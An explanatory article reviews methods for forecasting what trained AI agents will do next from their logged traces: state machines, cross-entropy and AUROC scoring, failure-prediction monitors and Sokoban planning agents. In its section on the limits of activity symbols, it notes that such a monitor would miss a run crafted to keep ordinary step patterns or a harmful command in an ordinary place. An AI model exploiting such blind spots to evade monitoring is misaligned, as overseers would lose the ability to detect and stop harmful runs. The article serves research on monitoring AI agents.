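# Forecasting what a trained AI system will do next from records of its past behaviour

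## What is being forecast, from what, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting the behaviour of a trained AI system means estimating what the system will probably do from records of what it has already done. For example, a user might give a bug report to a coding agent, a language model that works on a software project by issuing commands. The agent searches the code, edits a file and searches again. An observer might then want to predict what the agent will do next and whether the run will end with the bug unfixed. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses this sequence as a worked example, in which the agent then executes code. In the paper's records of SWE-agent, a widely studied coding agent, 84.3% of runs failed. An observer could therefore predict failure before reading a single step and usually be right, but the prediction would be nearly useless.

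The target system, or agent, is the trained system whose behaviour someone wants to forecast. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns everything it has seen so far into probabilities of actions. Its environment (the repository, the tools, the user) responds to each action with an observation. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) formally defines the environment so that this response can be random. A trace is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and, for language models, written reasoning from one run. A log is a collection of traces. The forecaster can be a table of counts, a second neural network, or the target system itself answering questions about its own future. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a forecast reaches.

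The contents of a trace depend on who set up the logging. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found logs that record the inputs and results of each call, timings and token counts, permissions, and any plans or reasons the model wrote out. Ordinary logs leave out the inner state, the network's intermediate computations. Wang and colleagues also warn that even a detailed log may not contain the evidence needed to answer a particular question.

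### Four targets

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put the task in one general form. The forecaster estimates

P( f(future trace) | past ),

where f picks out the feature of the future that somebody cares about. Chung and colleagues worked with game-playing agents and took "the past" to be the current state and action, which is enough when the board shows everything that matters. A language-model agent may act on something it read forty steps ago, so there the past means the whole prefix, the trace up to the present point.

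Different choices of f give four common targets. We can illustrate them with a toy agent that has two actions, edit and test. It normally alternates between them, but on one step in ten it repeats its previous action.

The simplest target is the next action. If the toy agent has just edited, the right forecast is 90% test and 10% edit. For real agents, the difficulty depends heavily on how finely one describes an action. Cho and colleagues reduce each message to a kind of activity, such as "search" or "edit", and their datasets contain between 6 and 42 kinds. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) sets the harder task of predicting both the tool and the object, such as a particular file. On 67.0% of steps, the agent moved to an object it had not visited before. On those steps, a predictor that drew its candidates from the latest tool output had the right object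 among its top three guesses 32.6% of the time, compared with 7.2% for one based on how often objects come up in the repository.

A forecast can also cover a sequence of actions, such as the next five. The toy agent's most likely sequence is perfect alternation, with a probability of 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. Small uncertainties at each step compound quickly. Chung and colleagues count a five-action forecast as wrong if any of its actions is wrong.

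An event forecast gives the probability that something happens at least once, at any time within the horizon. For the toy agent, the probability of a slip within five steps is 41%. Chung and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car running a red light within the next minute. They prefer this probability to the discounted count of occurrences that reinforcement-learning researchers often estimate, because a count can exceed 1 and is harder to interpret. A forecast of whether a run will fail is an event forecast whose horizon is the rest of the run. A good forecast can rise and fall during the run. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, note that the probability of success should drop after a harmful action and recover when the agent finds something useful.

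The last target is a rate across many runs. Over a million five-step runs of the toy agent, about 410,000 will contain a slip, and a forecaster can get that figure right without knowing which runs those will be. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) forecasts a rate for each prompt separately, namely how often a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, would give the same answer again on a fresh run. A company may instead want to know what share of millions of conversations will show some fault, including a fault too rare to have turned up in testing.

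### Why having the policy is not enough

Anyone who holds the target system's weights can compute the probabilities of its next action by running it on the trace so far, provided that the trace already includes the latest observation. Chung and colleagues stress that computing later actions requires observations that do not exist yet.

Suppose a coding agent is about to run a project's tests, and will submit its work with probability 95% if they pass and 5% if they fail. Even someone who knows both numbers exactly can only say that the overall probability of submission is between 5% and 95%, unless they also know how likely the tests are to pass, which depends on the code. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* concludes that, in practice, what an agent has just seen in tool outputs is the main guide to its next move.

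Randomness in the policy adds to the uncertainty. Chung and colleagues removed this randomness by making their agents greedy, so that each always took its most probable action. Language models usually sample their output from a probability distribution, so two runs from an identical prefix can differ as early as the first word.

A forecaster with a perfect copy of the environment could avoid these problems by running the target many times from the present point and counting the outcomes. Raghu and colleagues define the true probability of success this way, as the frequency of success over many continuations from the same prefix under a fixed policy. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied this method to coding agents. Using 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, they rebuilt intermediate states of failed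 runs, restarted two frozen agents from them, and obtained curves of success probability for 47 and 60 failed runs. A code repository can be restored to an earlier state, but an exchange with a live customer or a sent email can't be undone. Even where reruns are possible, Levy and colleagues regard them as too expensive to carry out for every query to a deployed system. These limits explain the interest in forecasters that read a trace once.

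### Neighbouring tasks

Imitation learning uses the same records to train a copy that acts well. Its designer can leave out the target's mistakes, and often trains only on successful runs. A forecaster has to assign those mistakes the right probability. In a test by Cho and colleagues on a simulated customer-service agent, a language model predicted the next step correctly 50.3% of the time when given a summary of successful runs, and 52.2% when the summary also covered failed runs. The difference is small and comes from one dataset, but it is in the expected direction.

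Interpretability research tries to understand the mechanism that produces behaviour. That understanding would help a forecaster, and people often want it so that they can anticipate what a system will do, but forecasting does not require it. Chung and colleagues found that access to the hidden layers of two kinds of agent moderately improved forecasts of the agents' actions, even though they could not tell whether those layers contained plans or just a more convenient description of the board.

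People who debug agents also look for the step where a run went wrong, but this judgement about the past is an unreliable substitute for a forecast. Shen and colleagues asked frontier language models to mark the first mistake in a run. Models from different families marked the same step in only 21 of 57 cases, and the newest ones flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 runs that had succeeded. An agent can recover from a mistake, so a flagged mistake is not enough to tell how likely the run is to fail.

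Forecasting an AI system's behaviour involves the same arithmetic as forecasting elections or prices, but the evidence is better. An election happens only once, whereas forecasters can often run a frozen AI system many times from the same prefix. They can then check a forecast of "a 30% chance of failure" for a single case by counting how many runs fail, though this takes extra compute.

All of this assumes that the target's policy is frozen, and Chung and colleagues include that assumption in their problem statement. A chatbot with fixed weights that behaves differently after a long conversation is still frozen, because the conversation is part of the policy's input. A system whose weights keep changing through training is not frozen, and its old traces describe a policy that no longer exists. Even when the policy is frozen, the forecast can change what happens, for instance when an operator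 stops any run with a high risk score ("Forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast" covers this). The log then lacks the outcomes of the stopped runs, which are the ones the forecaster scored as riskiest. Raghu and colleagues can correct their scores for runs that hit a fixed step limit, but they state that the correction fails when a monitor stops the runs.

### Cross-entropy, calibration and AUROC

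Cross-entropy is the average, over steps, of minus log2 of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is measured in bits per step, and lower is better. If the toy agent alternates strictly, a forecaster that uses only how often each action occurs must assign 50% to each action and scores 1 bit per step. One that uses the last action can assign 100% to the correct next action and scores 0. With the 10% slip rate restored, the forecaster that uses only frequencies still scores 1 bit. One that uses the last action and assigns 90% to alternation scores 0.15 bits on the nine steps in ten when the agent alternates and 3.32 bits when it slips, an average of 0.47. Assigning 99% would give an average of 0.68, and assigning 100% would give an infinite score at the first slip. The logarithmic score behind cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get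 the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events forecast at 90% should happen 90% of the time. AUROC measures ranking. For failure forecasts, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), AUROC is popular because it requires no cut-off between "will fail" and "will succeed" and because it copes with imbalanced data. For the toy agent, one can compute AUROC for the event "the next action is a test".

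| Forecaster of the toy agent with 10% slips | Cross-entropy (bits per step) | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows frequencies only, says 50% | 1.00 | yes | 0.50 |
| Knows the last action, says 90% | 0.47 | yes | 0.90 |
| Knows the last action, says 99% | 0.68 | no | 0.90 |

Real agents look much like the toy on the first measure. Cho and colleagues found that, on SWE-agent, a forecast that treats every kind of step as equally likely has a loss of 4.59 bits. Using the overall frequencies reduces the loss to 2.85 bits, and also using the last activity reduces it to 1.07 bits.

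The 50% forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point about any forecaster that repeats the base rate, such as one that gives every SWE-agent run an 84% chance of failing. They also show that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole run. Suppose a run has two steps and each succeeds half the time, so a 50% forecast is calibrated for both. Multiplying the forecasts gives a 25% chance that both steps succeed. But the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails.

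AUROC has the opposite weakness. It doesn't detect overconfidence, so the last two rows of the table have the same AUROC although one of the forecasters is badly overconfident. Raghu and colleagues measured how large this effect can be on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a test of agents that use tools to serve customers. A language model stated its confidence at each step, nearly always as 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Rescaling those numbers to match observed success changed AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the logarithmic score by 5.67 nats, or about 8 bits. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a modest number of near-certain forecasts on failing runs could account for much of that improvement. After rescaling, the forecasts were only 0.008 nats better than always forecasting the base rate, so the model's stated confidence had contained almost no information about success.

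A high AUROC can also come from comparing attempts at different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that ignores the runs themselves and gives every attempt its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90. There are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. In 81 of them, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair wrongly, and the other 18 are ties within a task, which count as half. Comparing only attempts at the same task gives an AUROC of exactly 0.50.

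The same thing happens at full scale. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested predictors on 80,036 SWE-agent runs. One that knew only how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 when all runs were pooled. Another, which read the first five turns of the run, scored 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within a task. Knowing which tasks are hard helps to decide where to use computing time, but it gives no reason to stop one attempt at a task rather than another. In simulations with a fixed budget, early stopping began to help only when the within-task score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Cho and colleagues' score of 0.799 for predicting failure on SWE-agent is pooled and comes from complete traces.

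The timing of a forecast matters as much as what it is compared with. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked five measures of an agent's uncertainty across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through a run, none had a mean AUROC above 0.60. The best measure, the agent's stated confidence, reached 0.85, but only at completion, when it was too late to intervene. Even scoring at the halfway point makes a forecaster look slightly better than it is, because nobody knows how long a run will be while it is still going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore count turns from the start.

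## Predicting the next step with a small model of the agent's states

The toy agent's last action contains everything in its past that helps to predict its future. An observer who remembers its last ten actions can forecast no better than one who remembers only the last. Theorists call a summary with this property a state. Formally, a function s of the past is a sufficient state if

P( future | past ) = P( future | s(past) )

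for every past that can occur. The toy agent needs only two states, "just edited" and "just tested". A small set of states is attractive because each one comes up often in a log, so a forecaster can estimate what follows it by counting. For real agents, the question is how far one can shrink the summary before the forecasts suffer.

### How much an agent can remember

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) defines an agent's state as everything that determines the next prompt, which is the most any summary of the agent would need to include. A function turns the state into a prompt, and the model returns a completion. The harness, which is the program that surrounds the model and carries out its commands, then computes a new state from the old state and the completion. If the model is frozen, the current state fixes the probability of every possible next state. But there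 are too many states to estimate these probabilities by counting transitions in a log. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 100,000 tokens of text, there are 10 to the power 500,000 possible full-length prompts, so a log will hardly ever contain the same one twice.

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a finite set of states is enough to model an agent depends on the memory the agent carries from one step to the next. If that memory has a fixed maximum size, a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and labelled transitions between them, can generate exactly the traces that the agent can produce. An agent that opens subtasks within subtasks, to any depth, and returns to them in reverse order needs a machine with a stack. An agent that can write unlimited notes and reread any of them can in principle carry out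 any computation, so no general procedure can decide whether it will ever reach a given bad state.

Agents of the same design can differ in whether a finite machine can represent them. A ReAct agent, which alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, may be equivalent to a finite machine if it rereads only a fixed window of its history, but not if it can keep and reread an unlimited scratchpad. Operators usually limit steps, tokens or storage, which makes a finite model possible again. Vardhan's *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* uses a classical criterion, the Myhill–Nerode index. Two pasts belong to the same group if, after either one, the agent would respond identically to everything that could happen next. The index is the number of groups, and a finite machine can implement the agent only if that number is finite.

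Koohestani and colleagues let two situations share a state if the agent has the same moves available in both, even if it nearly always edits in one and nearly always tests in the other. For forecasting, two situations should share a state only if each move is also as likely in one as in the other. The size of the agent's memory limits how many such states there can be, but that limit is far too high to be useful, so the forecaster has to learn from traces how many matter.

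### From messages to a machine

Cho and colleagues summarised the agent's past behaviour using only the type of its most recent step, which is almost the smallest summary possible. Four of the seven authors work at Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and provided the computing. The authors declare no competing interests, but they recommend the method for monitoring deployed agents, which is close to the company's business.

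The procedure first gives each message an activity symbol. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is the tool's name. If it carries an action label, the symbol is that label. For agents that write commands, the symbol is a category chosen from the command's first word. Any other message gets a symbol made from the sender's role and the type of content. In the SWE-agent records, 175 different commands fall into a handful of categories such as search, edit and execute.

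The activity sequences then go into a prefix tree, in which every distinct beginning of a run has its own node. Cho and colleagues illustrate this with the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute". Its tree is a single branch of six nodes, counting the root. The two searches have separate nodes because different steps came before them.

The merge step then joins all nodes reached by the same activity, so the two search nodes become one. The machine now has five states, one for the start and one for each activity (user, search, edit and execute), and the path from search to edit and back has become a loop.

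One trace is too little data to estimate probabilities, so suppose the log holds ten copies of this run plus one run in which the agent went straight from its first edit to execute. The transition counts are then as follows.

| From | To | Count |
|---|---|---|
| start | user | 11 |
| user | search | 11 |
| search | edit | 11 |
| search | execute | 10 |
| edit | search | 10 |
| edit | execute | 1 |

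Cho and colleagues drop any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. Here they would drop the step from edit to execute. Finally, they turn the counts into probabilities by add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation of every activity so that nothing gets a probability of zero:

P( next is a | state q ) = ( count of a after q + 1 ) / ( all counts after q + number of activities ).

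After a search, the forecast is 48% (12/25) for edit, 44% (11/25) for execute, and 4% (1/25) each for user and another search.

In this example, the merge also discards information that would improve the forecast. The agent in this log always edited after its first search and executed after its second. A forecaster that used the last two activities could distinguish "user, search" from "edit, search" and would predict both steps correctly. The merged machine treats both cases the same and scores about 1.1 bits on each step.

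In return, the machine accepts runs that are not in the log, such as the sequence "user, search, execute" or a run with any number of repeats of the loop. This matters because runs seldom repeat exactly. The 2,000 SWE-agent runs contain 1,730 different sequences of activities.

Across twelve datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. The merge always produces one state per activity plus a start state, so a log with 42 kinds of activity gives 43 states however simple or complex the agent's behaviour is. It is therefore also unsurprising that the number of states was the same on every random split of the data. In an explanatory article from June 2026, Cho and colleagues also argued that three different methods give nearly the same number of states. One of the three was a hidden Markov model, which infers unlabelled states from a sequence, but according to the later paper, they had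 set its number of states to match their own.

Cho and colleagues have also withdrawn the claim in their conference abstract that the machine is "provably minimal". Because the log is finite, the smallest machine that accepts exactly the observed beginnings of runs has no loops, so it cannot be the merged machine. The August 2026 version explains this and calls the merged machine a directly-follows automaton, a record of which activity has been seen to follow which.

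### Gold's theorem

A log contains only sequences the agent produced, not examples of sequences it would never produce. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learning from such positive examples. His learner sees examples from an unknown set of sequences one at a time and guesses the set after each one. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. Gold proved that no single learner can succeed for every set that a finite-state machine can generate.

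For example, an agent that repeats a loop of searching and editing might be limited to seven loops, or it might have no limit. Suppose a learner has seen runs with up to seven loops and guesses that there is no limit. If the true limit is seven, no later run will correct the guess, because every run of the limited agent is also a possible run of the unlimited one. A more cautious learner could always guess that the limit is the largest number of loops seen so far, but if there is no limit, it will keep changing its guess forever.

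The theorem does not rule out learning a narrower class of machines. Suppose one assumes that only the last activity determines what can come next. With a fixed list of activities, there are only finitely many such machines, and a learner can simply add each new pair of neighbouring activities as it appears. Cho and colleagues work out how long this takes. If the machine has r transitions and each one appears in a run with probability at least p, then

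N ≥ (1/p) × ln( r/δ )

independent runs are enough to see all of them with probability 1 − δ. For SWE-agent they use 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which gives 693 runs. The answer is sensitive to p. For transitions that occur in one run in 10,000, the same formula gives about 69,000 runs, and the filter would still delete any transition that had turned up only once. A machine built this way is a poor place to look for rare misbehaviour.

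Gold's theorem also does not rule out good probability estimates. It concerns learning the exact set of possible sequences, and it does not assume that examples arrive with any particular frequency. When a log is a random sample of an agent's runs, the absence of a behaviour is evidence that it is rare. If 5% of runs had more than seven loops, a log of 1,000 runs would almost certainly contain some. A forecaster can therefore closely estimate how often such runs occur without ever knowing whether the number of loops has a limit. Cho and colleagues go further than the theorem when they write that it forces every method that learns from positive examples to trade compactness against fit.

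Cho and colleagues' comparisons with older algorithms show that a method can merge too few states or too many. RPNI, a classic method from 1992, merges states unless the merged model would accept a forbidden sequence. Cho and colleagues had no forbidden sequences to give it, and their implementation merged almost nothing. On SWE-agent, it hit a time limit and ended with 59,510 states. Most of those states had very few visits, and with add-one smoothing over 24 activities, a state visited once gives only 8% to the activity that followed and 4% to each of the others. RPNI averaged 3.40 bits per step over five datasets, worse than ignoring the past altogether. EDSM, a related method, merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence.

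Both algorithms lacked an input they need, so the paper's headline 2,380-fold reduction in the number of states on SWE-agent comes from comparison with a method that could not work. Alergia is a fairer comparison. It learns from positive examples and merges states when their continuations have statistically similar frequencies. Its model had 35 states on SWE-agent, compared with 25 for the merged machine, and fitted new runs equally well.

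### How good the next-step forecasts are

The twelve public datasets contain between 184 and 8,337 runs each and cover coding, web browsing, control of desktops and phones, customer service and teams of agents. Cho and colleagues built each machine from 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest, where the machines had a matching transition for at least 99.7% of steps. On the datasets where this was tested, they also rejected at least 99.9% of sequences made by shuffling real runs. Much of what the machines capture is turn-taking. In one customer-service dataset, a message from the assistant is always followed by one from the user, and shuffling a run soon breaks that pattern.

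In repeated cross-validation on five datasets, the machine's cross-entropy averaged 0.93 bits per step, against 2.44 for a forecaster based only on how often each activity occurs. Part of this gap may come from a weak baseline. The frequency forecaster scored 2.85 bits on SWE-agent, but the paper's separate estimate of the entropy of SWE-agent's activities is 2.16 bits, and a well-fitted frequency forecaster should come close to that. The reduction in uncertainty is still large for a method that takes milliseconds to build. By the paper's entropy estimates, knowing the last activity removes 51% of the uncertainty on SWE-agent, 56% on the web-browsing dataset Mind2Web and 68% on SWE-smith, a set of synthetic coding tasks.

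The forecaster is practically a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before. Cho and colleagues confirm that the two agree to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets. They also add the machine's state to a model that already uses the last five activities, and credit the state with the average gain of 0.155 bits. But the state is just the last activity, so it can't add any information to that model, and the gain must come from how the two versions pool their counts. Adding the state to a logistic regression on the previous seven activities improved the average score by only 0.019 bits, from 0.748 to 0.729.

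Longer memory helps more. Cho and colleagues also trained two small neural networks, an LSTM and a Transformer, on the same activity symbols with up to 50 steps of context. They report that both come within 0.05 bits of the seven-activity regression on every dataset the two tests share. Their tables support this for SWE-smith, where the LSTM scored 0.439 bits and the regression 0.460, but not for SWE-agent. There the LSTM scored 0.507, which is 0.18 bits better than the regression's 0.686, and the plain machine scored 1.07. The networks were tested on a single split of the data, but this slight difference in protocol is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

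In the SWE-agent records, about half of all steps (49.9%) are "user" messages, which carry the computer's reply to the agent's last command. These are easy to predict because a reply almost always follows a command. The machine loses accuracy after a reply, because it is then in its "user" state whatever the agent did before, so its forecast is just the overall mix of commands. Edits are the most common command, at 16.6% of all steps. A forecaster that always guesses a reply after a command and an edit after a reply should therefore be right on about 66.5% of steps, slightly more than the 65.7% that the machine's top guess got right.

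By this estimate, the machine correctly predicts about a third of the agent's own choices. The LSTM's top guess was right on 85.0% of the same steps, or roughly 70% of the agent's choices if it also gets the replies right. So the last activity is far from a sufficient state for SWE-agent, even for predicting only the next activity symbol.

### Giving the machine to a language model

Cho and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to predict the next activity. They gave it the run so far and either the machine's probabilities or the routines extracted by Agent Workflow Memory, a method that collects common action sequences from successful runs so that agents can reuse them. (The section "Training a system on predictions of its own behaviour" discusses putting such forecasts in the agent's own prompt.) The language model was more accurate with the machine's probabilities on all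 eight datasets, and six of the differences were statistically significant. The table shows the percentage of steps for which the top guess was right. The last two columns give the accuracy of the machine and the LSTM without a language model, where Cho and colleagues report it.

| Dataset | Language model with workflow memory | Language model with machine | Machine alone | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
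| SWE-agent | 67.7 | 70.5 | 65.7 | 85.0 |
| SWE-smith | 74.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 65.5 | 81.2 | 81.1 | – |
| OSWorld (desktop control) | 55.0 | 70.7 | – | – |
| ATBench (safety) | 47.8 | 62.5 | – | – |
| Tau2-Bench airline | 56.5 | 57.3 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Tau2-Bench retail | 52.9 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 80.7 |
| Tau2-Bench telecom | 28.5 | 45.6 | 61.8 | 81.2 |

The two language-model columns come from smaller samples than the last two, so small differences between the two pairs of columns mean little. But on all three Tau2-Bench suites, the language model did clearly worse than it would have by copying the machine's most probable activity. The LSTM beat both methods wherever the table gives a figure for it, except on SWE-smith.

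The perfect score on SWE-smith is hard to believe, because Cho and colleagues estimate that 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next activity remain after the last activity is known. With nine possible activities, a forecaster who knows only the last one must therefore be wrong on at least about 8% of steps.

Some of the advantage over workflow memory comes from explaining the log's format to the language model. In the example prompt that Cho and colleagues print, a customer-service agent has just looked up an order. According to the machine's summary, a tool reply follows in 100% of past cases, and the language model predicts the step correctly. With workflow memory, it predicts that the assistant will speak to the customer. A tool call always gets a reply, so predicting this step requires no insight into the agent's choices.

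Presentation also mattered a great deal. On the retail suite, the language model was right 27.6% of the time with no summary and 52.2% with the complete machine, slightly below workflow memory. It reached 65.1% only when the prompt contained just the next-step probabilities and the 15 most common continuations. Cho and colleagues chose that format on the retail data, so the retail result is biased in their favour, but the format also did best on the seven datasets not used to choose it.

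### One machine for four language models

Tau2-Bench contains runs by four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same tasks. For each suite, a single state machine had a transition for every step that any of the four models took. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the harness, tools and tasks shape the pattern of behaviour more than the language model does.

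That machine was built from the runs of all four models, so a perfect fit to each is almost guaranteed. A better test is to build it from one model's runs and replay another's. The fit was then still high, at 0.962 on the airline suite, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom, so the models seem to make mostly the same kinds of moves in the same places. But fit depends only on whether a transition exists, not on how often an agent makes it, and Cho and colleagues found that the models differ in their transition probabilities. Predictors of failure also became less accurate when moved from one model to another, with the mean AUROC falling from 0.877 to 0.786.

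### Forecasting failure

To predict failure, Cho and colleagues replayed each run through the machine. For each state they recorded how often the run visited it, how long the messages were, how many errors occurred and when. They added five measures of surprise, such as the run's cross-entropy and its least probable transition, and trained a standard classifier on all of these. The classifier's AUROC on held-out runs ranged from 0.703 on SWE-smith to 0.941 on the telecom suite. On ATBench, which labels runs as safe or unsafe, it was 0.894.

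These scores come from complete runs, so they describe failures after the fact. The most heavily weighted feature on SWE-agent is whether the run ended by submitting its work, which Cho and colleagues found in 94.8% of successes and 55.7% of failures. The high telecom score needs particular caution because most tasks probably appear in both the training and the test data. All four models attempted the same tasks, and the authors split the data by shuffling runs. A classifier could therefore recognise a hard task from the tools it involves, a problem Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues demonstrated on SWE-agent.

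It is also unclear how much the machine itself contributes. Cho and colleagues prove that if successful and failed runs came from two such machines, the best possible test would compare a run's probability under each. On SWE-agent, that test reached an AUROC of only 0.626. Predictions from the features recorded for each state reached 0.813, but those features include message lengths and error rates, which the machine's transitions do not describe. A classifier that used only the sequence of activities, with no machine, reached 0.793.

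Finally, Cho and colleagues simulated a monitor that watches a run and stops it early. On SWE-agent, the monitor stops a run that has passed through a minimum number of different states and keeps returning to ones it has already visited. On average, it stops a run 32% of the way through. Of the runs it stops, 85.9% would have failed, and it catches 95.5% of all failures. The F1 score, which combines those two percentages, is 0.904. But they acknowledge that a monitor that stopped every run immediately would score 0.914, because 84.3% of SWE-agent runs fail.

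Of every 1,000 runs, 843 fail and 157 succeed. The monitor stops about 805 of the failures and about 132 of the successes, which is 84% of the successful runs. At the checkpoint nearest to the monitor's average stopping time, a quarter of the way through a run, the AUROC is 0.66. Even though this score pools different tasks, it is well below the within-task score that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found necessary for early stopping.

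A stricter threshold looks more useful. When the monitor stopped only the most repetitive runs, it caught 11.3% of failures and stopped no successful run. It stopped about 38 runs in the test set, and 38 runs picked at random would have included about six successes. On average, it stopped them 59% of the way through, so the saving is modest.

Repetition is a warning sign only in some settings. Failed SWE-agent runs contain about twice as many loops as successful ones, but on WebArena the successful runs loop more. Even on SWE-agent, 56% of the failures were short runs that nearly always ended in an ordinary submission. In these runs the agent apparently finished its work but got it wrong, which is hard to detect from a record of its activities. ProbGuard, a monitor that estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe state, is covered under "Predicting actions and events several steps ahead".

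### What the symbols leave out

In SWE-smith, every shell command becomes the symbol "bash", so a command that runs the tests looks identical to one that deletes the repository. An edit that fixes a bug also looks identical to one that introduces a bug. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of agent logs that records with the same structure need not have the same meaning. Cho and colleagues accept that their machine would not detect a run designed to keep the usual pairs of neighbouring activities. It would also miss an ordinary harmful command in an ordinary place.

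Finer symbols would help with this, but they soon run into the same problem as RPNI. If every combination of command and file were its own activity, the number of states would grow with the number of files, and each state would have few visits to learn from. Cho and colleagues expect their method to lose its advantages for agents with much larger sets of actions. Coding agents also keep moving on to new files, and a table of past transitions has no entry for a file that isn't in the log.

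## Predicting actions and events several steps ahead

To look further ahead than the next action, a forecaster has to allow for observations that nobody has seen yet. If the agent's next action is a₁ and the environment responds with o, the probability of the second action a₂ is

P( a₂ | past, a₁ ) = Σ P( o | past, a₁ ) × P( a₂ | past, a₁, o ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The last factor is the agent's policy. The factor before it describes the environment, which the forecaster has to learn or guess. Every further step adds another pair of factors. An early error also spoils the later forecasts, because they then describe a situation that the agent never reaches.

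Errors also compound from step to step, as they did for the toy agent. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its forecasts matched the exact next action 20.9% of the time, all of the next three actions 2.4% of the time, and all of the next five 1.2% of the time. If errors were independent, the last two figures would have been 0.9% and 0.04%. A forecaster that gets the first three actions right apparently gets the next two right about half the time, so its successes probably cluster in routine stretches of work.

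### Plans, hidden layers and simulations

An observer who can look inside the agent may do better. Chung and colleagues tested this in an early controlled comparison. They trained four kinds of agent, each on 25 million moves, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

| Agent | How it chooses a move | Inner state the forecaster sees |
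|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches ahead in a learned model of the game, using a fixed search procedure | The line of play that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Uses a learned model of the game in a way it has itself learned | All the lines of play it tried, with a summary of the search |
| DRC | Has no model of the game, but plays better with more time to compute | Hidden activations at each internal step |
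| IMPALA | Has no model of the game and shows no sign of planning | Activations of the last convolutional layer |

For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained neural networks on logs of 1,000 to 50,000 moves to forecast its behaviour, and tested them on 10,000 other moves. The simplest forecaster received only the current board and action. Another also received the agent's inner state. For DRC and IMPALA, they also ran the agent's policy for five steps in a world model, a neural network that imitates the game, and gave the simulated moves to the forecaster.

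With the largest log, the forecaster for MuZero predicted all five of the next actions correctly 40% of the time from the board and action alone, and 87% when also given the plan. If the five steps were independent and equally hard, accuracy per step would have risen from about 83% to 97%, cutting errors roughly sixfold. The plan could have been less useful, because MuZero searches again before every move and may abandon its earlier plan. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The hidden layers of DRC and IMPALA improved forecasts only moderately.

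For the event forecast, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Plans improved these forecasts too, but the hidden layers of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because those networks had learned to ignore a detail that never affects the reward. MuZero and Thinker had an advantage because Chung and colleagues had trained these agents' world models to reproduce the whole board, including the blue square. Plans may be less useful for forecasting an event if the agent's world model leaves out the relevant detail. Chung and colleagues point out that this matters when a badly designed reward ignores something people care about.

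Simulation-based forecasts for DRC and IMPALA were better than the plan-based forecasts for MuZero and Thinker, on both actions and events. The world model was nearly perfect and the agents always took their most probable action, so a single simulated run was almost the same as the real one.

Chung and colleagues then made the world model worse in three ways:

- They shrank the network. In one example, the smaller model let the player push a box through a wall, and it lost the blue square.
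- They made the game ignore the agent's action 25% of the time. The world model could represent only one outcome per action, and all five actions take effect in just 24% of five-step stretches.
- They displayed the player up to one step away from its true position. In the example they show, the player disappeared from the model's predictions.

In these settings, action forecasts based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. Chung and colleagues explain that a planner can choose sensible moves with a model that predicts rewards and values roughly correctly, even if it predicts the board incorrectly. In a simulation, the policy takes the incorrectly predicted board as its input. The agent may never have encountered such a board in training, and it can respond quite differently than it would in the real game.

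Neither approach was consistently better at predicting events. A forecaster may know the agent's next five moves and still be unable to tell whether they lead to the blue square, if the model no longer represents where the square or the player is.

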